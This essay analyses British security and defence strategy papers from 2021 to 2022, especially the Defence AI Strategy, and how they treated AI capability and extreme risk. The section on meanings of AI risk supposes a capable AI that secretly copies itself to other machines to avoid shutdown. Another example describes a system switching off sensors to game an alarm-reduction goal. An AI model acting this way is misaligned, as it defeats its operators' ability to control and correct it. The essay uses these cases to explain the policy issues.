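# Advanced AI in British security and defence strategy, 2021–2022

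## The documents and the question asked of them

Between February 2021 and June 2022, British government bodies published six papers that dealt, wholly or in part, with what artificial intelligence (AI) meant for the country's security, armed forces and economy. Two of them matter most. The UK Government's *Global Britain in a Competitive Age* (2021), usually called the Integrated Review, was a plan for security, defence, development and foreign policy, with AI as one subject among dozens. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022), or Defence AI Strategy, was the Ministry's first plan for adopting AI across the armed forces and the offices that support them. In 2023 ministers made the dangers of the most capable AI models a priority. It is an open question whether the security papers prepared the way for that change or worked against it.

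### Six papers in sixteen months

- February 2021: GCHQ's *Pioneering a New National Security* explained how Britain's signals intelligence agency intended to use AI, and under what ethical rules.
- March 2021: the Integrated Review set the government's aims in security and foreign policy up to 2025, and made an advantage in science and technology one of the four.
- March 2021: the Ministry of Defence turned those aims into plans for the armed forces in the Defence Command Paper, *Defence in a Competitive Age*, which Wikipedia's *Integrated Review* dates to 22 March.
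- September 2021: the civil departments published the National AI Strategy, a ten-year plan to encourage long-term investment, spread AI through the economy and settle how to govern it.
- 15 June 2022: the Ministry of Defence published the Defence AI Strategy, whose four objectives ran from making the department "AI ready" to influencing how the technology develops worldwide.
- 15 June 2022: the Ministry issued a companion policy statement on safety, law and ethics, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022).

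All six documents appeared after the Covid-19 pandemic began. In *Global Britain in a competitive age*, an article that shares the Review's title, the military historian Hew Strachan (2021) writes that Boris Johnson announced the Review on 26 February 2020, a few weeks before the first national lockdown, and attributes its delay until March 2021 to the virus. The pandemic also led officials to move much of their consultation online and re-examine the classified National Security Risk Assessment, the government's list of the gravest dangers facing the country.

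Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 came before the last two papers but probably influenced them less than the dates suggest. Ben Wallace, then Defence Secretary, wrote about the war in his foreword to the Defence AI Strategy, but the chapters that follow do not mention it. The papers also contain traces of an older draft. The policy statement at one point refers readers to the "Defence AI Strategy 2021". The strategy lists the opening of a new Defence AI Centre among its immediate priorities, although some chapters earlier it reports that the centre reached its first working stage in April 2022. Most of the thinking on AI therefore looks older than the invasion, and the war is a weak explanation for what the UK Ministry of Defence wrote about the technology's dangers.

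### What a British strategy document is

A strategy document sets out what ministers intend. Unlike an Act of Parliament, it is not law that courts enforce, and the next government can drop it without repealing anything. Any force it has comes from ministers' authority over their departments and from the money the Treasury attaches to it.

The more formal kind is the command paper, which a minister lays before Parliament, nominally at the monarch's command, and which is numbered in a running series. The title page of the Integrated Review gives its number, CP 403, and names the Prime Minister as the person presenting it. "Policy paper" is a looser label that the government's website uses for policy statements of any rank. The UK Ministry of Defence released the Defence AI Strategy under that label. Jeremy Quin (2022), then Minister for Defence Procurement, told the Commons about it in a written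 statement, *Defence AI Strategy Launch*, and placed copies in the House library. The Integrated Review is also labelled a policy paper online, so the name under a document's foreword is a better guide to its standing than the label. Johnson wrote the foreword to the Review and committed the whole government, while Wallace, who wrote the one to the Strategy, could commit only his own department.

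The Review influenced budgets indirectly. The UK Government described it as "a guide for action" and said that its framework had steered the 2020 Spending Review, in which the Treasury divided money among departments, and would inform later ones. That Spending Review came in November 2020, four months before the Integrated Review was published, so the published text gave a rationale for sums that ministers had already settled. Defence received an increase of more than £24 billion in cash terms over four years, including at least £6.6 billion for research and development. The intelligence agencies received a further £695 million for research. Ministers named AI among the purposes of the defence research money but gave no separate figure for it, so the Review does not show how much the government meant to spend on AI.

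Each department was also to write an Outcome Delivery Plan for acting on the Review. Ministers would receive regular reports on performance against these plans, and the National Security Council, the committee of senior ministers that settles security policy, would oversee the process. This set up a way to report progress but left departments to fill in much of the content later. Strachan judged the Review aspirational and light on specific policies and their delivery.

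The Ministry of Defence required every front-line command, budget holder and head of function to send a formal response to the Defence AI Strategy within six months. The second permanent secretary (the department's deputy civil service head) and the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff were to approve the responses, take responsibility for an implementation plan and review progress once a year. A refresh was due after two years. Yet the Ministry included no overall sum for AI in the strategy and stated that AI in defence had "no single overall owner".

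That arrangement puzzled people outside the department. In a later committee hearing, according to the transcript published by the UK Parliament, a questioner asked who was in charge. James Cartlidge, the minister giving evidence, replied that the Secretary of State was ultimately responsible and that Paul Lincoln, the official beside him, was responsible day to day. Lincoln then described a set of boards, a policy unit that reported to him and a separate group of delivery organisations under a general. The answer was coherent, but it shows how much the strategy depended on many parts of the department each choosing to act. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, a directive that took the two 2022 papers as its starting point, later gave more detailed direction.

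### Who wrote them

Papers of this kind have many drafters and seldom a known author, but the Integrated Review is an exception. Policy Exchange's *The Integrated Review* (2021) names John Bew, Johnson's adviser on foreign affairs, as the Review's lead author. Bew had run a programme at Policy Exchange, a think tank, until 2019, and it was claiming credit for many of the Review's ideas. Its account of how much he carried over from his old job therefore calls for some caution, but it had little reason to mislead readers about his role.

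Bew and the Deputy National Security Adviser were among the senior officials who held more than 100 meetings with over 20 countries. A public call for evidence drew more than 450 submissions. Officials also set up "red teams", groups that attack a plan from an opponent's point of view.

GCHQ's paper opens with a foreword by its director, Jeremy Fleming. The National AI Strategy came from the civil side of government, where a small unit, the Office for AI, led the work. No single drafter of the Defence AI Strategy is known. The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, a policy team that the Ministry created in 2018, was responsible for AI policy and was to lead the refresh. Laurence Lee, the Ministry's second permanent secretary, presented the strategy at an industry conference in London (Lee 2022, *Artificial Intelligence for Our Defence and Security*).

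Outsiders had a larger part in the 2022 papers than their military subject might suggest. The Ministry developed its ethical principles with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body since renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTAU). The Ministry's policy statement and RTAU's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) both describe the work as joint. The Ministry says the consultation took over 18 months and involved more than 100 experts, which places its start around the end of 2020. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank concerned with extreme risks, also commented on parts of earlier drafts of the strategy and welcomed several commitments as reflections of its advice. These consultations show that advisers had access, but how much any one of them changed is harder to establish because the advisers themselves usually report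 it.

### Four terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people can. Narrow AI, by contrast, does one kind of task, such as finding vehicles in satellite photographs. The Ministry's Defence AI Strategy uses the term "general AI" for AGI.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. This is difficult because people state goals incompletely. A system rewarded for reducing the number of alarms on a network might learn to switch off the sensors, which satisfies the instruction but defeats its purpose. The Ministry also wrote in its policy statement of ensuring that its use of AI "aligns with our values", but this concerns the conduct of the people using the technology rather than the goals the system pursues.

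An extreme risk is a risk of very great harm, usually one that experts judge unlikely in any single year. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. All existential risks are extreme, but most extreme risks are not existential. For example, a pandemic that killed fifty million people would be a catastrophe, but humanity would survive it. The Ministry used both adjectives in 2022 without defining them.

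### Security framing

Security framing means presenting a subject as a matter of national security, and so claiming priority for it, and often money or exceptional measures as well. The idea comes from securitisation theory, whose main text is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde.

The three asked what happens when someone in authority calls a danger a security problem, leaving aside how real the danger is. In their account, a person with standing, such as a minister or a general, declares that something of value, the "referent object", faces a threat to its survival. The referent object is most often a state or a nation. The speaker then argues that the threat justifies steps outside the ordinary rules of politics, such as secrecy or emergency powers. The attempt succeeds only if an audience accepts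 the argument, and until then it is only a "securitising move".

The British papers are a doubtful case by that strict standard. The UK Government wrote in the Integrated Review that it would raise science and technology "to the highest importance as a component of our national security", which is a claim to priority. It followed this mostly with the ordinary work of government, namely research budgets, delivery plans and new units, and nobody suspended normal politics for the sake of AI. The looser term "security framing" fits better because it covers claims to attention and money as well as to emergency powers.

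Framing an issue as a security threat can bring resources quickly, but it also tends to hand the issue to the state's security institutions and narrow the debate about goals. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde generally preferred to see problems return to ordinary political bargaining. They also observed that the framing takes hold most easily when the threat is to a limited community, such as a nation with rivals, and that appeals on behalf of all humanity had a weaker record. This matters for AI because an existential risk, as defined above, threatens everyone, including rivals, whereas an "existential threat" in securitisation theory is a threat to the survival of whatever the speaker wants to protect, which is commonly one country.

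### What "AI risk" can mean

British officials described at least four different things as risks or threats. These have different causes and call for different remedies, and a government can work on one while neglecting another.

The most familiar danger is an adversary armed with AI. In this case the technology works, and the harm comes from the intentions of whoever holds it. The UK Ministry of Defence recalled that Houthi forces in Yemen badly damaged a Saudi frigate in 2017 with an uncrewed boat full of explosives. The Ministry noted that such boats may only be able to steer to a preset position, but that the spread of AI could give groups like the Houthis far more dangerous weapons. GCHQ also warned that adversaries were considering how to use AI against British interests. The usual responses are deterrence, export controls, better defences and AI of one's own.

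A second meaning is the failure of one's own systems without any enemy action. Suppose an army trains an image recogniser on pictures of desert and then uses it in a snow-covered forest, where it marks a farm tractor as a missile launcher. The UK Ministry of Defence listed unpredictable behaviour in new or complex surroundings among the main challenges of adopting AI in its policy statement, together with bias in training data and gaps in responsibility. The remedy is assurance, which means testing and evidence that give people justified confidence in how a system will behave.

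Conflict could also escalate by accident between forces that both use AI. The Ministry explained that a human cannot always supervise a weapon in real time, giving the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the ship's defences may have to fire faster than a person could react. If two such ships faced each other across a tense stretch of water, one system could misidentify a radar echo as an incoming missile and fire, the other could respond, and a battle could be under way before either captain had understood the first alarm. This could happen even if both systems were well built and neither government wanted a war. Better testing at home would only partly help, because the danger lies in how the two systems interact. Reducing it also requires agreements, or at least talks, with the rival.

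The last meaning is AI that escapes human control. For example, a highly capable system told to keep a military network running might work out that it couldn't do so if operators shut it down, and secretly copy itself to other machines. Unlike a system that malfunctions in the ordinary way, it would be competently pursuing a goal that nobody intended. This failure of alignment becomes more serious as systems become more capable. Proposed remedies include alignment research, tests for dangerous capabilities and limits on what developers build or release.

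These dangers overlap. An enemy could make a British system fail by corrupting the data it learns from, a case the UK Ministry of Defence discussed. The remedies can also conflict. The natural response to an adversary's AI is to adopt one's own faster, but the Ministry warned that some systems would malfunction if states let safety standards slip in "the rush to field new battlefield capability".

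In praising the Integrated Review, Policy Exchange drew a related distinction between planning around threats, by which it meant long-term rivalry with identifiable opponents, and planning around risks, which it called "by definition un-strategic". A threat-based scheme easily covers an adversary armed with AI, but not an AI system beyond anyone's control, because such a system has no rival government behind it. This was a think tank's reading, not official doctrine, and the government kept using its National Security Risk Assessment throughout. The distinction is still a reason to ask whether each British paper of these years that mentions the dangers of AI is referring to an adversary's use of AI or to a loss of control over it.

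### Two claims about 2023

In 2023 the government turned its attention to the most capable AI models, first creating the Foundation Model Taskforce to work on them and then hosting an international summit at Bletchley Park in November. One claim is that the papers of 2021 and 2022 helped bring this about by treating AI as a security matter. The rival claim is that this treatment drew official attention toward capability and competition with other states, and away from the dangers of the technology itself.

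## How capable an AI the documents expected

Both claims depend partly on what kind of AI officials had in mind. A government that expects better image recognition and quicker logistics will worry that rivals may get them first or that its own systems may fail, but it has much less reason to prepare for a system that escapes human control. The best evidence of what officials expected is in the Defence AI Strategy, where the Ministry of Defence defined AI, sorted it into kinds and gave examples from its own projects.

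### What "transformative" meant

The UK Ministry of Defence called AI "perhaps the most transformative, ubiquitous and disruptive new technology". Some researchers who study AI's long-term effects use "transformative" to mean a much larger change, so readers may wrongly infer from the shared word that these researchers and the ministry agreed.

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the American grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) used "transformative AI" in the stricter sense, to mean possible future AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In a separate note, Open Philanthropy distinguished this from the usual talk of "transformative technologies" or a "4th industrial revolution". It put the chance of such AI by 2036 at 10% or more, but conceded that many people would disagree.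 For a measurable threshold, the survey *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) used AI that replaces people in at least half of economically useful work.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, complained that most people who used the word left its meaning vague. They separated three kinds of change:

- **Change in one important domain.** Nuclear weapons permanently altered war and diplomacy without spreading through the economy.
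- **A general-purpose technology.** Electricity began with much room for improvement and ended with many uses, and it changed industries far from its own.
- **A change in civilisation itself.** The agricultural and industrial revolutions altered how most people lived.

All three levels of change are "practically irreversible", meaning that no group could undo them, however motivated, but they differ greatly in size. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plotted average world output and war-making capacity over roughly 4,000 years, and both lines turn sharply upwards at the industrial revolution. No single technology, including electricity, had as broad an effect as that revolution.

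Most of the Ministry's sentences in the Defence AI Strategy describe a general-purpose technology or a change in how armed forces fight.

| What the Ministry wrote | What would change | Closest meaning |
|---|---|---|
| AI could "rewrite the rules of entire industries" | The economy, sector by sector | General-purpose technology |
| AI would be "powering the 4th Industrial Revolution" | The economy as a whole | General-purpose technology, despite the wording |
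| Projects should deliver "transformative operational capability and advantage" | The conduct of war | One important domain |
| Defence must become an "AI ready" organisation | The department | Ordinary organisational reform |
| Britain's AI sector is "as vital now as coal and steel were in the industrial age" | National power | Closest to the industrial revolution |

The UK Ministry of Defence took the phrase about rewriting the rules from the National AI Strategy, so its economic case came from the civil departments. It used "4th Industrial Revolution" in the sense that Open Philanthropy distinguished from its own. The Ministry also promised a "once-in-a-generation technological shift", which is much smaller than a change that has happened twice in human history. Its comparison with coal and steel is more ambitious, but it described British companies and universities as a national resource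 and did not predict how their products would affect society.

The Ministry's workforce plans also suggest that it did not expect machines to take over half of all useful work. It declined to assume that AI would reduce the number of people it needed, and made "human-machine teaming", in which people and software share the work, its default approach. In one passage the Ministry did write that AI's potential to "supplement or replace human intelligence" raised fundamental questions about human agency and accountability, but in the next sentence it returned to the adoption of AI, which it called irresistible.

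### The definition and the autonomy spectrum

The UK Ministry of Defence defined AI as "a family of general-purpose technologies" that may enable machines to do tasks normally requiring human or biological intelligence, especially when the machines learn the tasks from data. The definition covers both a program that sorts invoices and a machine that could do any intellectual job. It sets no upper limit on capability and does not distinguish modest systems from powerful ones.

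A diagram near the start of the strategy, the Autonomy Spectrum Framework, comes closest to providing a scale. It has five steps:

1. Human operated: a person does the work.
2. Operator assistance: the system helps that person.
3. Task autonomy: the operator starts a pre-set task, and the system carries it out independently.
4. Conditional autonomy: the operator selects an action, which the system performs under supervision and in specified conditions.
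5. Highly autonomous: the system makes its own decisions within goals that people have defined.

The Ministry drew bands beneath the steps to show the technologies involved. The bands for data science, robotics and the automation of business processes span every step. Narrow AI runs from the third step to the end, while "general AI", or AGI, sits under the fifth step only. General AI does not appear in the strategy's running text, and the Ministry gave no definition, date or probability for it.

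The Ministry recognised AGI as a category and associated it with the most autonomous systems. But its spectrum measured how much a person supervises a machine, not how much the machine can do. A missile-defence system may choose and fire at targets unaided but be useless for anything else, while a program that can answer questions on law, chemistry and poetry may do nothing until somebody types a request. The spectrum had no step for a system that was very general but not very autonomous, which is how the most important AI products of the next few years began.

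The description of the fifth step also assumes that a highly autonomous system will stay within the goals people give it, which alignment researchers regard as the hard part.

### AI Now and AI Next

For planning, the UK Ministry of Defence mainly divided AI by how ready it was to use. "AI Now" meant mature techniques, such as machine learning and advanced statistics, that the armed forces could use quickly with little or no adaptation. The Ministry wanted them for financial and personnel systems, logistics, maintenance and the analysis of surveillance data. "AI Next" meant "next-generation" and "generation after next" capabilities that might give a decisive edge in battle. Local teams would choose and buy most AI Now technology, while the Ministry expected to manage AI Next centrally, at least at first, through its science and technology programme.

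The labels also affected security policy. The Ministry started from the assumption that most commercial AI Now technology could be open to global competition, while AI Next was likely to need stronger protection, possibly including guaranteed access to suppliers in Britain. This ties sensitivity to how experimental or specifically military a technology is. A commercial model already on sale but powerful enough to be dangerous would fit the scheme badly.

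A further diagram shows how the Ministry thought defence AI might evolve from AI Now towards AI Next. It has three segments:

- **Edge AI** means running AI on or near the device that collects the data, such as a drone that has lost contact with its base. The items include AI on the sensor, learning in the field and "federated learning", in which several machines train a shared model without pooling their data.
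- **Trustworthy AI** covers systems that recognise their own uncertainty, keep partly working when something breaks and hand control back to a person smoothly.
- **Broad AI** includes narrow AI, "machine common sense", interactive AI, AI supplemented with stored knowledge, and "meta-learning", or learning how to learn new tasks.

Broad AI is the segment of the diagram that concerns general capability, and it shows that the Ministry expected systems to become less specialised. The diagram has no item for scale, the practice of training much larger models on much more data, which was how the leading companies were making their systems broader. One of its items, "green AI", usually means the opposite, a search for models that need less computing power.

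The Ministry wrote that in many cases there was "significant uncertainty" about the usefulness of these technologies, their transformative effect and when they would mature. It expected some of its investments to be dead ends.

### The systems the Ministry described

The case studies in the strategy show more concretely what it meant by AI. One describes Exercise SPRING STORM in Estonia in May 2021, which the UK Ministry of Defence called the first use of AI on a British Army operation. Soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade tried out a machine-learning engine that processed data on terrain and surroundings to help them plan. The engine used supervised learning, in which people train a program on examples with known answers. The Ministry reported that the engine saved significant time and produced results at least as good as the human team's, but it gave no figures.

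Project SPOTTER detects chosen kinds of object in classified satellite images, so that software can watch a site around the clock and alert an intelligence analyst when something changes. Its developers used open-source frameworks, including YOLO and Mask R-CNN, that outside researchers had published several years earlier. A sister project, SQUINTER, does similar work with radar images. Both are useful, but neither is at the frontier of AI research. SPOTTER can find the types of object its developers trained it to find, but it cannot explain what a foreign army is doing or write the analyst's report.

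The Royal Navy's minehunting programme, Project Wilton, shows how much independence the Ministry would accept from a narrow system. One controller sets an objective for three uncrewed vessels, which then revise their plan as they find new threats and reassign any free equipment. This is close to the fifth step on the Ministry's spectrum, where it placed general AI, although the vessels only hunt mines. The agreement with industry was worth £25 million, and the vessels were still in trials.

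The strategy's foreword also imagines a future of AI tools for particular tasks. Wallace pictured a soldier whose portable device recommends courses of action from drone footage, along with autonomous supply vehicles and laser weapons that detect targets very quickly. To reassure readers, he asked them to think of the AI-enabled devices in their homes. That comparison suits a smart speaker or a phone camera much better than a machine that could do most of a planner's job.

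### What was public by June 2022

By then several companies were instead building large language models, which are programs trained on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next. In training, these models acquire many skills that nobody programmed separately. In August 2021 researchers at Stanford University proposed the broader term "foundation model" for a model that is trained on wide-ranging data and can be adapted to many tasks.

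The UK Ministry of Defence named neither in the running text of the strategy. It came closest by listing natural language processing as a branch of machine learning and warning of the automated production of disinformation. The PDF edition adds a chart of "illustrative AI opportunities" and four annexes on governance, the Defence AI Centre, strategic background and national engagement. None of these titles indicates a technical forecast.

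Three systems show what a well-informed reader could have known:

- **GPT-3**, which the American company OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It could translate, summarise, answer questions and write simple code. Users could often teach it a new task by typing a few examples, with no retraining. OpenAI sold access to it, and dropped the waiting list in November 2021.
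- **PaLM**, which Google described in April 2022, was about three times as large. It could solve many arithmetic problems that take several steps and explain some jokes. Google did not release it to the public at that time.
- **Gato**, which the London company DeepMind described in May 2022, was much smaller but more varied. A single network played video games, captioned pictures, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. It did many of these things poorly.

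GPT-3 is the most relevant system here because it had been public for two years. OpenAI's researchers described its ability to pick up tasks from examples as a kind of meta-learning, which appears on the Ministry's diagram of future technologies. A technology the Ministry expected to evolve was therefore already on sale in an early, unreliable form.

The strategy soon looked dated. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, five months after the Ministry published the strategy. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-4, had scored in around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, compared with around the bottom tenth for the previous model. Other researchers later questioned that ranking, but few doubted the size of the improvement, and models have advanced a long way since.

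### An oversight, or a reasonable limit?

The strategy's thirty endnotes are some evidence that the UK Ministry of Defence missed the main line of progress in AI. They cite government papers, investment figures and international rankings, mostly from 2020 and 2021, but no research papers about AI models. The Ministry knew that companies were driving the technology. It wrote that private investment far exceeded that of governments and that "technology titans have become geopolitical powers", but it said almost nothing about what those companies were building.

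This is partly excusable because PaLM and Gato appeared in the ten weeks or so before publication, when most of the strategy was probably already written. The published PDF still contains the word "DRAFT" at the start of the chapter on adoption. It would be unreasonable to expect officials to rebuild a departmental strategy around two new research papers. GPT-3 is older, so it is a fairer test of what the strategy should have considered.

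The better argument in favour of the UK Ministry of Defence is that it was writing about adoption. Its aim was to "dramatically accelerate the adoption" of AI-enabled systems, according to the record of the launch statement at Parallel Parliament (2022), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings. The obstacles to adoption were mundane. The Ministry admitted that its data was often badly curated and sometimes thrown away. It had cloud computing for material marked Official Sensitive, but did not expect to have it for Secret material until the end of 2022, or for anything above that until 2024. A 2022 plan for the armed forces built around GPT-3 would have been a poor one, because an analyst could not responsibly have typed secret intelligence into a model on an American company's servers, and GPT-3 often stated falsehoods with confidence.

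The Ministry also chose to organise its research around five military problems, including surveillance, command and control, and countering new weapons. It told suppliers to work on its main capability challenges rather than explore "cutting-edge technologies for their own sake". This is sensible advice for a buyer, who otherwise pays for impressive demonstrations that no unit can use, but it is less helpful for spotting a technology that arrives from outside and has no obvious military purpose at first.

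Later practice fits the reading of the strategy as a plan for adopting AI. In January 2024, according to techUK's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre publishes Defence AI Playbook*, the Defence AI Centre published the *Defence AI Playbook*, the collection of applications that the strategy had promised. The Playbook consists of case studies of AI in development or use, and in her foreword Commodore Rachel Singleton described an organisation moving "from start-up to scale up". More than a year after ChatGPT's release, the Ministry still needed to show its own staff what ordinary AI could do for them.

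The strategy also covered more than adoption. Its fourth objective was to shape AI developments worldwide, and in the chapter on that objective the UK Ministry of Defence told policymakers to understand and "even to anticipate" the main strategic changes that AI would bring. It wanted its knowledge of "AI futures" to inform its wider analysis. The chapter should therefore have explained, if only in a paragraph, that a few companies were building increasingly general systems by making them larger, and that nobody was sure where this would lead. The focus on adoption explains the Ministry's choice of projects well, but it does not excuse this omission.

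### What unpublished work could change

The published text may understate what officials knew. The UK Ministry of Defence promised to "maintain" horizon-scanning programmes, which look for early signs of important change, and to link them closely to universities and leading companies. The word "maintain" suggests that such programmes already existed. The Ministry also had its own research laboratories and intelligence analysts, and it planned to use war games and red teams to study the strategic effects of AI. Any of these could have produced an unpublished paper on large language models.

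Officials in the civil departments had thought about more general systems, since they had included a sentence on the risks of AGI in the National AI Strategy nine months earlier. The Ministry also knew where to find outside advice. It listed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge among the country's strengths in AI ethics and safety, and Whittlestone worked there when she and Gruetzemacher wrote their paper on the meanings of "transformative".

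An internal assessment dated 2020 or 2021 that discussed GPT-3 and the effects of scale would show that the Ministry knew about them, although it would raise the question of why the strategy left the subject out. It would do less to change a judgement of the strategy as a set of instructions, because the commands and budget holders who had six months to respond, and the companies deciding what to offer, worked from the published text. That text prepared them for better sensors, faster planning and more independent vehicles, and gave them little reason to think about general-purpose models.

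## Catastrophic and existential risk in the documents

In its strategy, the Ministry of Defence planned mainly for narrow AI systems but also promised to consider "extreme and even existential risks". Two earlier government papers help explain that phrase. In March 2021 ministers used equally grave language about the natural environment, and in September 2021 the civil departments wrote about AGI that does not share human goals.

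### The Integrated Review and the future of humanity

The last of the Integrated Review's four objectives was to build resilience at home and overseas. The UK Government accepted that nobody can predict or prevent every risk, and promised to get better at anticipating, preparing for and recovering from crises. It gave priority to climate change and biodiversity loss, and came close to calling them existential risks when it said it expected them to "threaten the future of humanity" if states left them unchecked.

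Johnson made climate change and biodiversity loss the government's "number one international priority". The Review restated the aim of net zero emissions by 2050, set a target of cutting emissions by at least 68% from 1990 levels by 2030, and committed £11.6 billion in climate finance for other countries, including £3 billion for nature. Britain was also due to host the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow in November 2021. The government therefore backed a warning about humanity's future with money, deadlines and diplomacy, which gives a standard for judging what it later wrote about AI.

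In its assessment of trends up to 2030, the Review credited AI with speeding up scientific discovery. The dangers it expected from new technology in general included attacks through cyberspace and space, disinformation, weaker communities, disruption to jobs and wider surveillance. A short case study of AI described Britain's "early lead" and promised a review of the country's needs so that it would stay ahead of its competitors. In a separate passage, the Review warned that the spread of "novel military technologies", along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, would pose significant challenges to strategic stability, the condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or to escalate. That passage did not name military AI, although it is an obvious example of such a technology.

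The same assessment called another novel pandemic a "realistic possibility" and judged it "likely" that a terrorist group would carry out a successful chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack by 2030. British intelligence analysts usually use "realistic possibility" to mean a chance of roughly 40 to 50% and "likely" to mean 55 to 75%. If the assessment followed that convention, it gave both events near an even chance.

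A horizon of 2030 also made it easier to leave out advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI ran to 2036, so an official could have accepted it and still omitted the subject from a forecast that ended six years earlier. But officials did look past 2030 when they had a trend to extend, citing about 3.5 degrees of warming by the end of the century and a rise in annual deaths from drug-resistant infections from 700,000 to 10 million by 2050. They had no comparable projection for the dangers of AI, and experts disagreed widely about those dangers.

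### Non-aligned AGI in the National AI Strategy

Six months later, the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) described AI in terms much closer to those of the researchers who worry about it. Its passage on "the longer term" opens with a history of failed predictions. It says that since the 1950s, periods of hype had given way to "AI winters", when interest and funding fell, because the promised results always remained about twenty years away.

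The paper conceded that AGI might seem like science fiction but did not dismiss it, and said that concern about "non-human-aligned systems" was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". Its footnotes cited *Human Compatible* (2019), by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and a 2016 magazine article with "existential risk" in its title.

The National AI Strategy (2021) gave priority to today's systems. It expected AI to have effects comparable to those of the combustion engine, the car, the computer and the internet, "long before any system 'wakes up'". The last phrase is unfortunate because it suggests that the danger of AGI depends on a machine becoming conscious, when alignment can fail without consciousness. The strategy still took a "firm stance" that the government should watch how the technology developed, take the possibility of AGI seriously and steer it in a "peaceful,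 human-aligned direction".

The plainest statement is in the chapter on governance, where the UK government wrote that it took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes it would mean for Britain and the world. It distinguished "bad actors using AI" from "risks inherent in unsafe future versions of the technology itself". It also promised that central government would work with the national security agencies to consider narrow and more general AI as "a top-level security issue". This paper, at least, combined a security framing with concern about unsafe AI.

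Three actions followed from this:

- The Office for AI would coordinate work across government to assess long-term AI safety and risks. This would include judging how much technical expertise the government had and whether research infrastructure would be worth the cost.
- The government would set up medium- and long-term horizon scanning to improve its awareness of AI safety. It gave itself six to twelve months, which meant between March and September 2022.
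- Officials would work with national security bodies, defence and leading researchers to learn how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks". The timetable for this was the "next 12 months and beyond".

All three were promises to find things out, which was reasonable for a government that doubted its own expertise. The aim of the last was less settled, because its wording differed between two parts of the document. The aim was to anticipate and prevent catastrophes in the list of actions at the end of the governance chapter, but the summary table near the front described it as learning what the public sector could do to "safely advance AI and mitigate catastrophic risks". An official working from the table could have spent much of the effort on advancing AI.

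The government also did not keep strictly to the timetable. The same table listed the Defence AI Strategy among the tasks for the next three months, which made it due by late December 2021, but the Ministry published it almost six months late. By then the horizon-scanning work was also due or nearly due, and the civil departments had named defence as a partner in the work on catastrophic risks.

### Where the Ministry of Defence used the phrase

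The phrase "extreme and even existential risks" appears twice in the Defence AI Strategy. In the executive summary, the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that it "will" keep a broad view of threats, consider such risks and engage with allies and partners. In section 5.3, on future security policy, it wrote that it "must" keep a broad view of threats, consider such risks and ensure that its risk management was "suitably adapted to the uncertainty". The summary uses the firmer verb but omits the commitment on risk management.

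The Ministry took some of its wording from the National AI Strategy, which had already said that the UK government must "maintain a broad perspective on implications and threats". The civil strategy gave as one reason for this that AI was becoming "more general", and its sentence ended with the risks of unsafe future versions of the technology. The Ministry left out both points and added the words about extreme and existential risk. Its sentence sounds graver but gives less detail about what might go wrong.

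The rest of section 5.3 does not make clear what the Ministry meant. The Ministry mentioned semiconductor shortages, the strategic power of large technology companies and the division of the world's technology into separate blocs. It also feared that automated disinformation could "in extreme circumstances" overwhelm and paralyse national decision-making. That could be disastrous in a war, but none of these problems would by itself threaten humanity's survival. The dangers large enough to be called "existential" appear in the discussion of strategic systems that follows.

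### Weapons of mass effect and machine-speed escalation

In that discussion, the UK Ministry of Defence warned that "new weapons of mass destruction or mass effect" could undermine strategic stability. It did not define "mass effect". The term usually covers weapons that could disable or injure a society on a large scale without necessarily destroying much, such as a cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity for weeks.

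The Ministry did not explain how AI might help produce such weapons either, but software that designs proteins for new medicines might also help someone design a toxin. Control software might let one operator direct thousands of cheap armed drones, which would otherwise need thousands of pilots.

Its main remedy was to limit the spread of the technology. It proposed restricting the movement of components and hardware that "significantly enhance capability", controlling the movement of some data and working through existing export control arrangements. It conceded that many forms of AI would be everywhere, and that a state's "AI power" was difficult to measure or monitor. Inspectors cannot count copies of a program the way they count missiles in silos. Controlling hardware was the more practical part of the plan, because only a few factories make the most advanced chips.

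The other route to catastrophe was escalation. The Ministry expected AI-enabled forces to become faster and more numerous, to be hard to distinguish from ordinary ones, and sometimes to behave unexpectedly. The unexpected behaviour might result from a deliberate order, an interaction between systems or a cyberattack. The Ministry feared that reduced human involvement in, "or even control over", operations could create spirals of violence.

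Suppose an uncrewed British vessel comes close to a rival's nuclear-armed submarine. The rival cannot tell whether a commander ordered the approach, a software error caused it, or someone else has taken control of the vessel. Each explanation calls for a different response, and the submarine's captain may have only minutes to choose one.

The UK Ministry of Defence wrote that in a crisis it might be crucial to know whether a system used AI, and to what degree. It promised to work with allies on codes of conduct and other confidence-building measures, and called it "critical" to engage with potential adversaries too.

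It also suggested learning from finance, where firms and regulators have found ways to limit shocks in a fast and competitive business. For example, stock exchanges suspend trading when prices fall too quickly. The analogy is only partly helpful, because an exchange can impose a pause on all its traders, but nobody has the authority to impose one on two navies. The navies would have to agree on the rules beforehand and trust each other to follow them.

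### Human political control of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons make escalation a much more serious problem. The UK Ministry of Defence wrote that threats to satellites, early-warning systems and computer networks had already complicated nuclear deterrence, and that AI could disrupt it further by "encouraging machine-speed escalation". It also wrote that AI might make miscalculation less likely by allowing more complex modelling and better-informed decisions.

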